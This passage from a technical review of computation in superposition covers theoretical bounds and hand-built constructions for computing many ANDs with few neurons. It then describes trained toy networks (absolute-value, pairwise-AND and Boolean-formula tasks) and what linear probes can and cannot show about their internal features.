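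Fixing the order of the outputs also strengthens the bound. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 ANDs, the parameters need at least 118,000 bits if the order matters. If the network may produce the same ANDs in any order, Adler and Shavit's bound falls to about 56,000 bits. This any-order bound is zero when the list contains every pair of inputs, because there is then only one possible set.

### Why the all-pairs layer can be narrower

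The all-pairs layer of Hänni and colleagues computes about m²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. For large m, this is far below Adler and Shavit's minimum, but the two results don't conflict.

The counting argument limits an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. Adler and Shavit state in their appendix that it gives no lower bound for any particular function. Computing every pair in one fixed order is a single function, so a network built only for that task doesn't have to record which task it performs.

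The width also doesn't count the readouts. In the all-pairs construction, every AND has its own readout with one weight per neuron, so the ANDs can be put in any order by rearranging the readouts without changing the hidden layer. The readout matrix has M rows, which makes it large enough to store that order. Adler and Shavit's outputs go straight back into d neurons, so the d × d matrices have to encode every choice.

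This difference matters in deeper networks, where a later layer usually needs only some of the ANDs. Although the all-pairs layer computes all of them efficiently, the later layer's weights still have to specify which ones to use.

### Interference over several layers

In a deep network, one layer's errors become part of the next layer's input. The lower bound from Borobia and colleagues implies that with 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, some pair of features must interfere by at least 0.03 under any linear readout, relative to a signal of 1.

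If each layer then doubles the error, 0.03 becomes 0.48 after four layers and 0.96 after five, at which point a false AND can look almost the same as a true one.

Boolean features offer a way out, because a correct value can only be 0 or 1. Adler and Shavit clean up each neuron's value z with two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(z - 1/4), then output 1 - ReLU(1 - 2y)

Any value of 1/4 or less becomes exactly 0, and any value of 3/4 or more becomes exactly 1. Values in between move away from 1/2, so 0.4 becomes 0.3 and 0.6 becomes 0.7. As long as each layer's errors stay below 1/4, none of them reaches the next layer, so the network can be as deep as necessary. After drawing the random codewords, Adler and Shavit can also test every input with at most two active features and draw new codewords if any answer is wrong.

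Hänni and colleagues use a separate correction layer. It takes m Boolean features in d neurons, with m up to about d^1.5, and outputs the same features with the interference divided by a power of log d. It works only if the interference is already small, of order 1/√d apart from logarithmic factors, because a large error could make an inactive feature indistinguishable from an active one.

A deep network then alternates AND layers with correction layers. For a circuit with m features at each of L steps, Hänni and colleagues construct a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)s², ignoring logarithmic factors. L can grow as any fixed power of m. The construction requires that at most s features be active at each step, including the intermediate ones, and it works for all but a negligible fraction of such inputs.

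The main text only briefly sketches the proof of this theorem, and the proof of the correction layer is in an appendix. The result needs only the simple m^(2/3) estimate for the width of a single AND layer with overlapping inputs, not the doubtful √m, because the correction layer already requires a width of m^(2/3).

For large circuits with two active features, Adler and Shavit's width of √m log m is smaller, but Hänni and colleagues' width grows much more slowly with the number of active features, s. At s = 10, their factor of s² is 100, while Adler and Shavit's factor of s2^s is 10,240 and is multiplied by an extra log m.

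### Many small networks inside a large one

The same ideas can apply to whole circuits. *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post by Bushnaq and Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how to pack T small networks into one large network. The small networks can perform any tasks, as long as they tolerate some noise and only s of them receive an input at a time.

Each small network has a residual stream, a vector that its layers read from and add to. Bushnaq and Mendel place each stream in a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. They also assign each small neuron to several large neurons, about as many as the logarithm of the large layer's width. Averaging over them recovers the small neuron's activation, just as averaging over a codeword recovers an AND.

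Interference arises in two places. The random subspaces overlap, so a small network picks up stray input from the others. Small networks also share neurons, so a large neuron can misfire when another small network is using it. Averaging makes the misfires harmless in a wide enough network, so the stray input sets the limit. For one layer, its size is about

√(s × (parameters of all small networks)/(parameters of the large network) × log(width))

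multiplied by a factor for the sizes of the weights and activations. Keeping it below a fixed tolerance requires on the order of sTn parameters, where n is the number in each small network, along with a logarithmic factor. The capacity therefore depends on the number of parameters and not on the number of neurons. Apollo Research gives the same kind of reason as Adler and Shavit for why no construction can do much better: a network can't specify more operations than its parameters have bits to describe.

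The gain from superposition may be small at moderate sizes. Suppose each small network has 10 neurons per layer and a residual stream of width 10, and the large network has 10,000 neurons and a stream of width 1,000. Without overlap, 100 small networks fit into the large stream. If one is active at a time and the remaining factors in the formula are 1, the stray input is about 0.1 for 100 networks and 0.3 for 1,000. Superposition therefore fits ten times as many small networks if they tolerate noise of 0.3, but still only 100 if they tolerate no more than 0.1.

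These figures are for a single layer, and the original calculation for several layers was wrong. A commenter on the Apollo Research post reported that the noise was the same for one layer but grew too much from layer to layer. Inactive networks could cause this growth. Each receives a little stray input and, unless something switches the network off, turns it into stray output. All T networks may then disturb the next layer, although only s of them are active.

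*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a 2025 sequel by Linsefors and Bushnaq, confirms that the errors blow up in the first construction and changes the construction to prevent this. According to a correction added to the original post in August 2025, the main conclusions change little.

A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, gives each small circuit an on-indicator, which signals whether the circuit is active, and spreads it over six pairs of neurons. More copies would make the indicator more resistant to noise, but the error calculation assumes that no two circuits share more than one neuron, and at the sizes used this left no room for more copies.

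The tradeoff follows from counting pairs of neurons. If every circuit has a codeword of k neurons and no two codewords share more than one neuron, then any two neurons can occur together in at most one codeword. A layer of d neurons therefore has room for at most d(d - 1)/(k(k - 1)) circuits. With 1,000 neurons, the limit is 33,300 circuits for k = 6 and about 7,600 for k = 12.

Gibson's *Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* (2025) considers the easier case in which exactly one small circuit is active on each pass. Its hand-designed network uses sparse blocks of memory and makes no errors. Because no other active circuit can interfere, this result doesn't show how much error is unavoidable when several circuits run together.

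### Signs of error correction in a language model

If a trained network corrects errors between its layers, a small disturbance to its activations should fade before it reaches the output, while a larger one should not. A 2023 report by Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the activation vectors of the language model GPT-2 small, which are regions where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output. Hänni and colleagues call this "weak evidence" for error correction.

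Other mechanisms could also produce a plateau. The later layers may be insensitive to most directions, so that a disturbance persists but has no effect. GPT-2 rescales its activation vectors before using them, which cancels any change in length alone. Converting the final scores into probabilities also flattens differences. If a word leads its only serious rival by 4.6 points, its probability is 0.990, and increasing the lead to 5.6 raises this only to 0.996.

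A more specific test would compare the plateau's length in different directions. If a disturbance raised an inactive feature from 0 to 0.2, a threshold like Adler and Shavit's would return it to 0, but if the disturbance raised it to 0.8, the threshold would make it fully active. Moving along a feature's direction should therefore have little effect at first and then a sudden one. A random direction spreads the disturbance over many features, so its plateau should be longer. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, with 10,000 randomly placed features of unit length, the feature closest to a random direction would receive about 0.14 of the disturbance, so the plateau should extend about seven times as far as it does along a feature's own direction. If the model were equally insensitive in every direction, the two plateaus would have the same length.

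The comparison requires knowing the feature directions. A toy model's designer chooses them, but researchers have to estimate them in a language model. A poor estimate would behave much like a random direction.

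## The first trained example: absolute values of sparse inputs

In 2022, before any of these constructions appeared, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of every input feature. Its hidden layer was narrow, and the neurons shared the nonlinear computation. Gradient descent set the weights, so the experiment is evidence about which solutions training finds, which the proofs don't establish.

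### A task that needs its hidden ReLUs

Elhage and colleagues had already put a ReLU on the hidden layer of a storage network, whose outputs only had to reproduce its inputs. That network was a poor test of computation because the trained network avoided using the nonlinearity. If the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear. Without biases, a network with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many features.

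A linear network can't compute an absolute value, so this task forces the network to use its ReLUs. One hidden neuron isn't enough for a feature. Without a bias, ReLU(wx) is flat on one side of zero and a sloping line on the other, which gives only half of the V-shaped graph of |x|. Two neurons give both halves:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)

Each input feature is active with probability p, and an active feature takes a random value between -1 and 1. The network is

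h = ReLU(W₁x)  and  y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Training minimises the squared error (|xᵢ| - yᵢ)², weighted by a fixed importance Iᵢ for each feature and summed over all features. Unlike the layers in the proofs, this network also has a ReLU on every output.

With three features and six neurons, the network learned the formula above, using one neuron for each feature's positive half and one for its negative half. The weights could differ in size from those in the formula, because doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's behaviour.

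### A hundred features and forty neurons

The main experiment had m = 100 features and d = 40 neurons. At two neurons per feature, that is enough for only 20 features. Elhage and colleagues report that the task is easier to learn with more neurons, but they kept the network small so they could plot all its weights. They trained separate networks at seven levels of sparsity.

| p | Average number of active features | Neurons after training |
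|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Each serves one feature |
| 0.3 | 30 | Each serves one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few also respond slightly to other features |
| 0.03 | 3 | A few serve many features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | More neurons serve many features |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | The shared neurons serve even more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Every neuron serves many features |

At p = 0.001, about 90 per cent of inputs have no active feature, and about 95 per cent of the rest have exactly one. Features that share a neuron are therefore almost never active together.

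At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while the less important ones shared. Many shared neurons had a large weight to one feature and smaller weights to others. If the smaller weights are a quarter of the large one and only one input is active, the neuron can exceed a quarter of its maximum activation only when that input is the main feature. Someone looking only at the neuron's strongest activations would then think it responded to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in language models often look like this too.

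"Toy Models of Superposition" judged by eye, from plots of the weights, how many features each neuron served. It didn't use the loss to measure how much sharing neurons helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so the losses aren't comparable. Comparing each network with a naive solution on the same data would avoid this problem.

The importances also limit how much the sharing could help. Feature i had importance 0.8^i, so each feature counted for 20 per cent less than the one before. The 20 most important features account for 98.8 per cent of the total importance, features 21 to 40 for another 1.1 per cent, and the last 60 for about 0.013 per cent. A network that computed the first 20 features exactly and ignored the rest would therefore remove almost all of the error of a network that always outputs zero.

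This matters for whether the result counts as computation in superposition, which requires more functions than neurons. A network that computed 30 absolute values with 40 neurons would share neurons, since separate circuits would need 60, but it would still compute fewer functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the sparse networks do represent more features than they have neurons. But the features beyond the fortieth hardly affect the loss, so a good overall score would be almost no evidence that the network computes them accurately.

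### One neuron with unequal weights

To find out how the sharing worked, Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of one network with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons computed half of an absolute value in the ordinary way. The exceptions included two pairs of neurons with the same pattern, which the researchers call asymmetric superposition with inhibition.

One neuron in each pair serves two features. In their example, it has input weights of 2 and -1/2:

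A = ReLU(2x₁ - x₂/2)

The neuron contributes A/2 to output 1 and 2A to output 2. These output weights cancel the input weights, so the neuron supplies |x₁| to output 1 when x₁ is positive and |x₂| to output 2 when x₂ is negative.

The table compares this neuron with ReLU(x₁ - x₂), which has weights of equal magnitude and contributes equally to both outputs. Each pair lists output 1, then output 2.

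| Active input | Right answer | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| x₂ = -1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/4, 1) |

Equal weights cause an error of 1 in each output. With unequal weights, feature 2 disturbs output 1 by only 1/4, but feature 1 disturbs output 2 by 4. As long as each feature reaches its own output at full strength, the product of the two errors is always 1, so changing the weights can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

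Without correction, the error of 4 would add about 2.7 to the squared error of output 2 whenever feature 1 is active, averaged over the possible values of x₁. Leaving out the negative half of feature 2 would add only 1/6 whenever feature 2 is active. Since both features are active equally often, sharing a neuron without correction is far worse than not computing that half.

The other neuron in the pair makes the correction. It responds to a positive x₁ and has a large negative weight to output 2. If it contributes -5x₁, for example, output 2 receives 4 - 5 = -1 when x₁ = 1, and the output ReLU turns this into the correct answer, 0. Unequal weights concentrate the interference on one output, so a single source of inhibition is enough, whereas with equal weights both outputs would need correcting.

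### Why negative errors are cheap

When a feature is inactive, its absolute value is 0, so its output should be 0. The output ReLU turns any negative sum into 0, so inhibition causes an error only if the inhibited feature is active at the same time, which is rare when p is small. A positive error passes through the ReLU every time the interfering feature is active, and the squared loss penalizes large errors disproportionately.

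But this pattern saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also computes something else. Otherwise, the pattern uses two neurons to compute two halves, which two separate neurons could compute without interference.

The following weights, which are an illustration and not taken from a trained network, show how this can work. Neuron A stays as before, and a second neuron serves the positive half of feature 3 while also responding weakly to feature 1:

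B = ReLU(x₁/2 + 2x₃)

Before the output ReLUs, output 1 is A/2, output 2 is 2A - 8B and output 3 is B/2.

| Active input | A | B | Before the output ReLUs | After them | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1/2 | (1, 0, 1/4) | (1, 0, 1/4) | (1, 0, 0) |
| x₂ = -1 | 1/2 | 0 | (1/4, 1, 0) | (1/4, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 2 | (0, -16, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Two neurons now supply three absolute-value halves, with a total squared error of 1/8 over these inputs. If each neuron supplied only one half, the third would be missing and the error would be 1. The lower error depends on the output ReLU, because without it the -16 alone would add 256. The rank bound on squared error assumes a linear readout, so it doesn't apply to this network.

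The larger errors occur when several features are active. If x₂ = -1 and x₃ = 1, neuron B suppresses output 2 completely, although it should be 1. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = -1, the negative x₃ switches neuron B off, and output 2 is 4 instead of 0. More unequal weights would reduce the small errors from single inputs but make this rare error larger.

The arrangement therefore helps only if the inputs are sparse enough. Suppose the other half of each of the three features has its own neuron, all three features are equally important, and active values are always 1 or -1. That makes five neurons, one fewer than three separate circuits need. Sharing then has a lower expected squared error than leaving one half out if p is below about 0.09. At p = 0.01 its error is less than a quarter as large, but at p = 0.3 it is more than twice as large. The exact threshold depends on these weights, but the calculation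 shows why the same loss can be lower with separate neurons on dense data and with shared ones on sparse data.

The absolute-value network has ReLUs on its 100 outputs as well as its 40 hidden neurons, whereas the construction of Hänni and colleagues has a linear readout. The output ReLUs couldn't compute the absolute values directly from the inputs, because a ReLU applied to a weighted sum can't rise on both sides of zero. The hidden neurons therefore have to do nonlinear computation, but the output ReLUs can remove much of the interference.

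### How general the pattern is

Some of the network's weights didn't fit the traced pattern, and Elhage and colleagues believe these act as small biases that apply only under certain conditions. They also didn't trace a network from the sparsest setting, where every neuron serves many features and interference can come from many directions at once. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as established only in the toy network that Elhage and colleagues inspected.

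Outside researchers, including some at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, repeated several of the paper's storage experiments and published comments alongside it. In those comments, none of them mentioned repeating the absolute-value experiment. Elhage and colleagues asked whether absolute value is typical of computation in superposition or a special case. It is an unusually convenient target because each output depends on a single input and is never negative, so inhibition adds little error.

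In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that networks with more single-feature neurons reached lower losses on a different version of the task. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 input dimensions with a fixed random projection, and the network had to recover the absolute value of every feature from this compressed input. The network had biases on its hidden neurons and a linear readout, and it could have more neurons than features.

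The solution a network reached depended on how Jermyn and colleagues trained it. Starting the hidden biases at negative values usually wasn't enough to produce mostly single-feature neurons. They also had to use a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, or reduce weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Shared neurons in a trained network therefore don't prove that sharing gives the lowest loss, because training can settle on a worse solution. The comparison with the 40-neuron network is limited, however, because that network had too few neurons to give every feature its own circuit. Jermyn and colleagues also analysed only how some networks that recovered the features worked, and not how their absolute-value networks did.

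Inhibition did appear in another absolute-value experiment. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained toy networks on six features and found that unrelated features could both excite and inhibit an output. The paper is mainly about image recognition, where inhibition can have an obvious purpose, such as stopping a banana detector from responding to a duck's bill. But in a network with superposition, unrelated features can also excite and inhibit a detector just because they share neurons with it. A large negative weight is therefore weak evidence that two features are related in meaning.

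## Networks trained on every pairwise AND

The all-pairs AND task avoids two complications of the absolute-value network, in which ReLUs on the outputs removed much of the interference and most of the features hardly affected the loss. Its readout is linear, and all its outputs matter equally. In 2025, Newgas trained networks on this task to test whether gradient descent would produce a circuit like the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Training instead produced a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

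The standard network has m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 hidden neurons, and exactly s = 3 inputs are active at a time. There are 4,950 pairs of inputs, so the layer has about one neuron for every five ANDs. Each input has its own coordinate. Gradient descent with some weight decay trains both the hidden layer and the linear readout. The readout has a separate weight from each neuron to each output, so the network has plenty of parameters and lacks only neurons.

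### Making true ANDs count

With three active inputs, 3 pairs have both inputs active, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. Under squared error, a network that computes the three true ANDs exactly still has a higher loss than one that always outputs zero if interference pushes its typical error on the other outputs above 0.025.

Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that each of the three kinds of pair has the same total weight. Each true AND then counts 97 times as much as a pair with one active input, and 1,552 times as much as a pair with none. A network that always outputs zero has a weighted average squared error of 1/3. With this weighting, a network that gets the true ANDs right does better than that as long as its typical error on the other pairs is below about 0.7. Newgas used the square root of the average as the loss, which doesn't change how networks rank.

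Jake Mendel, a co-author of Hänni's, had met the same problem in earlier experiments. He explained in a comment on *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* that a network could get a low loss by outputting zero for every input, and that the loss function that had worked best so far gave extra weight to the outputs that should be 1. He thought lower powers of the error might train better than higher ones with that weighting.

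Newgas justifies the weighting by treating the readout as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs. This is an assumption, and a network that needed only a few ANDs might learn a different circuit. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, the forum post in which Newgas first described the work, lists training with a loss over only some of the pairs as a future experiment.

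The weighting also gives a good score to an answer that computes no ANDs. The sum 0.4(x₁ + x₂) is 0, 0.4 or 0.8 when neither, one or both inputs are active. Its weighted error is 0.067, or 0.056 with a better multiplier and an added constant. The naive solution, which covers only 1,000 of the ANDs, has an error of 0.27. A trained network therefore has to do much better than the naive solution before its loss is evidence that it computes ANDs.

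### Two weights and four classes of neuron

In the trained hidden layer, each neuron's weights cluster around two values, one positive and one negative. The values differ slightly between neurons, and the choice of which inputs get which value looks random. Newgas gives these as representative:

weight = 0.1 with probability q = 0.75, and -0.25 otherwise

So a neuron has about 75 weights of 0.1 and 25 of -0.25, which nearly cancel on average. Only the signs and the ratio of the two values matter, because the readout can rescale the activations.

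For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights to that pair.

| Class | Weight to x₁ | Weight to x₂ | Proportion | Neurons out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | q² | about 560 |
| B1 | 0.1 | -0.25 | q(1 - q) | about 190 |
| B2 | -0.25 | 0.1 | q(1 - q) | about 190 |
| C | -0.25 | -0.25 | (1 - q)² | about 60 |

A neuron can be in class A for one pair and class C for another. To read x₁ AND x₂, the readout averages the activations within each class and combines the four averages. If every neuron has a bias of 0.05 and no other input is active, the activations are:

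| Class | Neither input active | Only x₁ active | Only x₂ active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C - B1 - B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. When both inputs are active, the sums before the ReLU are 0.25 for A, -0.1 for each of B1 and B2, and -0.45 for C. Without the ReLU, the combination would be 0.25 - 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0. The other columns would also cancel to 0, because each weight appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The AND therefore comes entirely from the neurons that the ReLU switches off.

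The trained readouts closely match this combination, with positive weights on classes A and C and negative weights on B1 and B2. Each neuron in class C gets a larger weight than one in class A because class C has fewer neurons to supply the same total.

Other functions of the two inputs need only a different combination. For example, the exclusive OR is (20/3)(B1 + B2) - (40/3)C. Three inputs give eight classes, which are enough for any Boolean function of them, but the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

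### Interference that cancels on average

Other active inputs add 0.1 or -0.25 to each neuron, so the activations vary within a class. But when x₂ is inactive, a neuron's weight on x₂ has no effect, so classes A and B1 have the same average activation, as do B2 and C. The readout subtracts one class in each of these pairs from the other, so the average reading is zero however many other inputs are active. The sparse construction lacks this cancellation, and its average interference is (s - 1)q when one input of the input pair is active.

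What remains is random variation from the choice of weights. For 1,000 neurons with the weights and bias above, and three active inputs, the readings are:

| Active inputs in the pair | Right answer | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The weighted error is about 0.007, roughly a tenth of the error of 0.4(x₁ + x₂). Under unweighted squared error, the same readings would have a total error of about 64, while always outputting zero would have a total error of 3, so the circuit is a good solution only because of the weighting.

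Hänni and colleagues limit the largest error, which is a harder standard to meet. At these sizes, about 3 per cent of the pairs with no active input would be wrong by more than 1/4, the largest error of a readout taken straight from the inputs. A trained readout can improve on simple class averages, but Newgas reports the loss, not the largest error. The experiment is good evidence that training finds a shared circuit with a low average error, but it doesn't show that the network meets the standard in the proofs.

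### Why the learned layer is dense

Newgas explains the result by comparing the variances of the two circuits' readings. If β stands for the effect of the ReLU on the variance, and the two learned weights differ by 0.35, the formulas are

sparse construction: βs(1 - q)/(dq)

dense circuit: 1.96βs²/(dq(1 - q))

The dense formula has an extra factor of s because Newgas estimates that the total readout weight on each class has to grow as √s. In the sparse construction, q is log² m/√d, so the variance is of order s/(√d log² m). In the dense circuit, q stays near 0.75, so the variance is of order s²/d. Newgas concludes that the dense circuit is more accurate when s grows more slowly than √d/log² m.

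This argument doesn't explain the result at the sizes in the experiment. With natural logarithms, log² m/√d is about 0.67, so the "sparse" construction would connect each neuron to two thirds of the inputs. The formulas give a variance of about 0.0015β for that construction and 0.094β for the dense circuit, which is 64 times as large. The condition on s also fails, because three inputs are active and √d/log² m is about 1.5.

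But the variance leaves out average interference, which ruins the sparse construction at q = 0.67. Its average readout would be 1.67 when both inputs are active, 1.34 when one is, and 1.05 when neither is. It is fairer to choose q for this size of layer. The sparse construction does best near q = 0.1, where its weighted error is about 0.03, four times that of the dense circuit. If both readouts can also be rescaled and shifted by a constant, the errors are about 0.015 for the sparse construction and 0.005 for the dense circuit. Newgas's conclusion therefore holds for this network, largely because the dense circuit cancels its average interference.

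Newgas also suggests that weight decay favours dense circuits, because it penalises large weights and so encourages a network to spread a computation over many neurons. This can explain why the network avoids the naive solution. Newgas found no sign of one neuron per AND even when the layer had enough neurons for every pair. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, ignoring biases, the cheapest version of one neuron per AND has a sum of about 20,000. The dense circuit's is about 6,000 at any width, since a wider layer needs smaller readout weights. (Newgas's network outputs each AND twice, once for each order of the inputs, and both sums include this.)

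Weight decay is a weaker reason to prefer the dense circuit to the sparse construction. At q = 0.1, the sparse construction's sum is also about 6,000. It exceeds the dense circuit's sum only at lower q, where each codeword has fewer neurons and the readout weights must be larger.

Newgas leaves open why the network learns more positive weights than negative ones. An even split between 0.175 and -0.175, with a suitable bias, would give almost the same error for three active inputs (0.0056 instead of 0.0053, after rescaling). But its total squared weight would be about 30 per cent higher, so weight decay may cause the uneven split.

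### More neurons and more active inputs

Newgas plots the hidden weights of networks that have 20 to 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of them active. The same type of circuit appears at almost every width, with more noise in the narrower layers. Wider layers spread each AND over more neurons, so the variance is proportional to 1/d. With the weights above, increasing the width from 1,000 neurons to 4,000 would halve the standard deviations in the table of readings.

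More active inputs do more damage. They add noise to every neuron, and they also weaken the signal, because the four classes differ only by a fixed shift that matters less as the noise grows. For 1,000 neurons with the same weights, the effect is:

| Active inputs, s | Average reading of a true AND | Weighted error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

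The readout can restore a true AND to full strength, but this also amplifies the noise. At s = 10, the circuit's error is higher than that of the linear estimate 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.067 regardless of how many inputs are active.

Newgas's networks did start to change at about s = 10, particularly when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some learned roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂) for every pair, using their neurons linearly and computing no ANDs. The multiplier is consistent with the loss, since for an output of a(x₁ + x₂) the equally weighted errors add up to a² + (1 - 2a)², which is smallest at a = 0.4. In other networks, training changed only the readout and left the hidden weights at their random starting values.

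With 50 active inputs and 100 neurons, the weights no longer cluster around two values. The readout also no longer has positive weights on neurons with negative weights to both inputs (class C in the sparse case). This change of method is visible in a plot of readout weights against input weights, but not in the loss alone.

Two other experiments suggest that the exact two-valued pattern comes from the simple task. When Newgas mixed inputs with different numbers of active features, the hidden weights became less neatly two-valued. A network forced to use two values also trained more slowly than one with a free weight matrix, although it had far fewer parameters to learn. Newgas did not run a full sweep over widths and sparsity levels or test whether the loss follows the variance formula.

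### What a random layer already provides

The learned weights look randomly assigned, so an untrained layer might also compute the ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove that it can if it is wide enough. In their theorem, the hidden weights are drawn independently from a mean-zero normal distribution, and the biases are zero. For a fixed number of active inputs, a layer of about 1/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, almost certainly has a readout for each pairwise AND that is accurate to within ε.

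The proof uses only the signs of the weights. The readout for x₁ AND x₂ adds the activations of neurons whose weights to x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. If x₂ is inactive, the sign of a neuron's weight to x₂ is independent of its activation, so on average the two sums cancel and the readout is zero. If both inputs are active, weights with the same sign push a neuron's preactivation further from zero than weights that partly cancel. The ReLU keeps only positive preactivations, so neurons with matching signs have a higher average activation, and this difference gives the readout its signal for the AND.

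This is the same combination as A + C - B1 - B2. The two inputs' weights have the same sign in classes A and C and opposite signs in B1 and B2. Newgas's circuit is therefore a tidier version of what a random layer already contains.

In a later reply under the original post, Mendel estimated that the random layer's average error is of order 1/√d, with a constant he guessed to be below 10. For three active inputs, the standard deviation of the sign readout is about 7/√d, or 0.23 with 1,000 neurons. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5,300 neurons. A trained readout can do better because it can also use the sizes of the weights.

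The detailed proof requires all inputs to have about the same length. When each feature has its own coordinate, this means the same number of active features. A sign readout scaled for three active inputs gives about 1.4 for a true AND when only its two inputs are active. Hänni and colleagues handle varying numbers of active features by adding two layers that bring the inputs to a common length.

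Mendel and Newgas also tested random layers directly. Mendel and his colleagues trained a narrow network on the all-pairs AND task and on the matching exclusive-OR task, then measured the interference. They then gave the first layer new random weights, froze it, and trained only the readout. With 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as when they had trained the whole network.

Most of those errors were below 1/4, which for ANDs is only a little better than a readout with no hidden neurons. The exclusive OR is a harder test, because any weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant has a largest error of at least 1/2. Mendel still called the evidence weak, since the group had no good sense of how small an error had to be to count as success.

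Newgas's version of the control, with the hidden weights frozen at random values, gave a similar result. The trained readout showed much the same pattern across the four classes, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. According to a reply under the forum post, the loss was probably worse because some normally distributed weights are close to zero, and a neuron with such a weight contributes little to that input's ANDs, whereas two-valued weights let every neuron contribute fully.

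Training the hidden layer therefore made the ANDs more accurate, but most of what makes them readable was present at the start. A low loss on this task alone can't show that gradient descent learned to compute ANDs in the hidden layer. The evidence for learning is that the trained network is more accurate than the frozen one and that its weights take two values, which random starting values wouldn't produce.

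### When an AND is readable but unused

A probe is a linear readout trained on a network's activations to detect a property of the input. If a probe recovers x₁ AND x₂, the activations contain that AND in a form that a later layer could read. The random-layer theorem implies that this can happen even if no later layer uses the AND.

Newgas describes how the same thing could happen in a trained network. Suppose a layer of this kind has 100 inputs, and later layers use only the 2,450 ANDs that pair two of the first 50 inputs or two of the last 50. It may still be best to spread both groups over all the neurons, since averaging over more neurons reduces the noise. The 2,500 ANDs that combine an input from each group would then be readable too, although later layers don't use them.

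Hänni and colleagues draw the same lesson for language models. Sam Marks observed in 2024 that probes could recover the exclusive OR of arbitrary pairs of features in these models, which seemed odd because most of these combinations have no obvious use. A layer that mixes sparse features randomly enough would make such combinations readable by accident. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that the model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains a large share of the variance. They extend the warning to features found with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a few active directions.

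Marks also pointed out that a probe trained to detect x₁ only on data where x₂ is 0 could instead learn the exclusive OR of x₁ and x₂, because the two are identical on that data. They have opposite values when x₂ is 1. Newgas answers that the probe will usually learn x₁, because the exclusive OR needs larger readout weights. With the class averages above, the largest coefficient is 40/3 for the exclusive OR and 4 for x₁, so a penalty on large weights favours x₁. Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this preference for certain values of q.

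A frozen random layer of the same width is a useful control for any such probe. If the probe works as well on the random layer as on the trained one, its success is not evidence that training added anything. If it works better on the trained layer, training has made the AND easier to read, but this could still be a side effect of computing other ANDs.

To test whether the network uses an AND, a researcher has to change the AND's reading and observe the downstream effect. In the example with two groups of inputs, lowering the reading of a useful AND from 1 to 0 should change the outputs that depend on it. The same change to an AND across the groups should have almost no effect, apart from interference with other readings. A probe could detect both ANDs equally well despite this difference.

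## Networks trained on Boolean formulas

The layers that Adler and Shavit designed by hand compute a chosen list of ANDs by giving both inputs of each AND the same codeword. In 2025, Adler and colleagues asked whether gradient descent would find such codewords in a network trained only to output the value of a logical formula. It did, even when the network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so that sharing neurons was unnecessary.

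### Eight ANDs and sixteen neurons

The network has 16 Boolean inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Its task is to compute this formula, in which ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR:

(x₃ ∧ x₁₁) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₀ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₁₂) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₁₅) ∨ (x₈ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₁₄)

Each AND in the formula is a clause, and every variable appears in exactly one clause. The output should be true when at least one clause is true.

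Training minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The training data are 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six active variables. Only 14,876 different inputs like this exist, so the training set contains many repeats. A low training error is therefore weak evidence about how the network reaches its answers, and the weights are more informative.

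The inputs aren't very sparse either. The formula is true for 7 per cent of the possible inputs with two active variables and 78 per cent of those with six. If each number of active variables is equally common, a network could be right about 74 per cent of the time by counting the active variables and answering "true" when there are at least five, but it would have to use the clauses to do better.

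### Both inputs of an AND share a codeword

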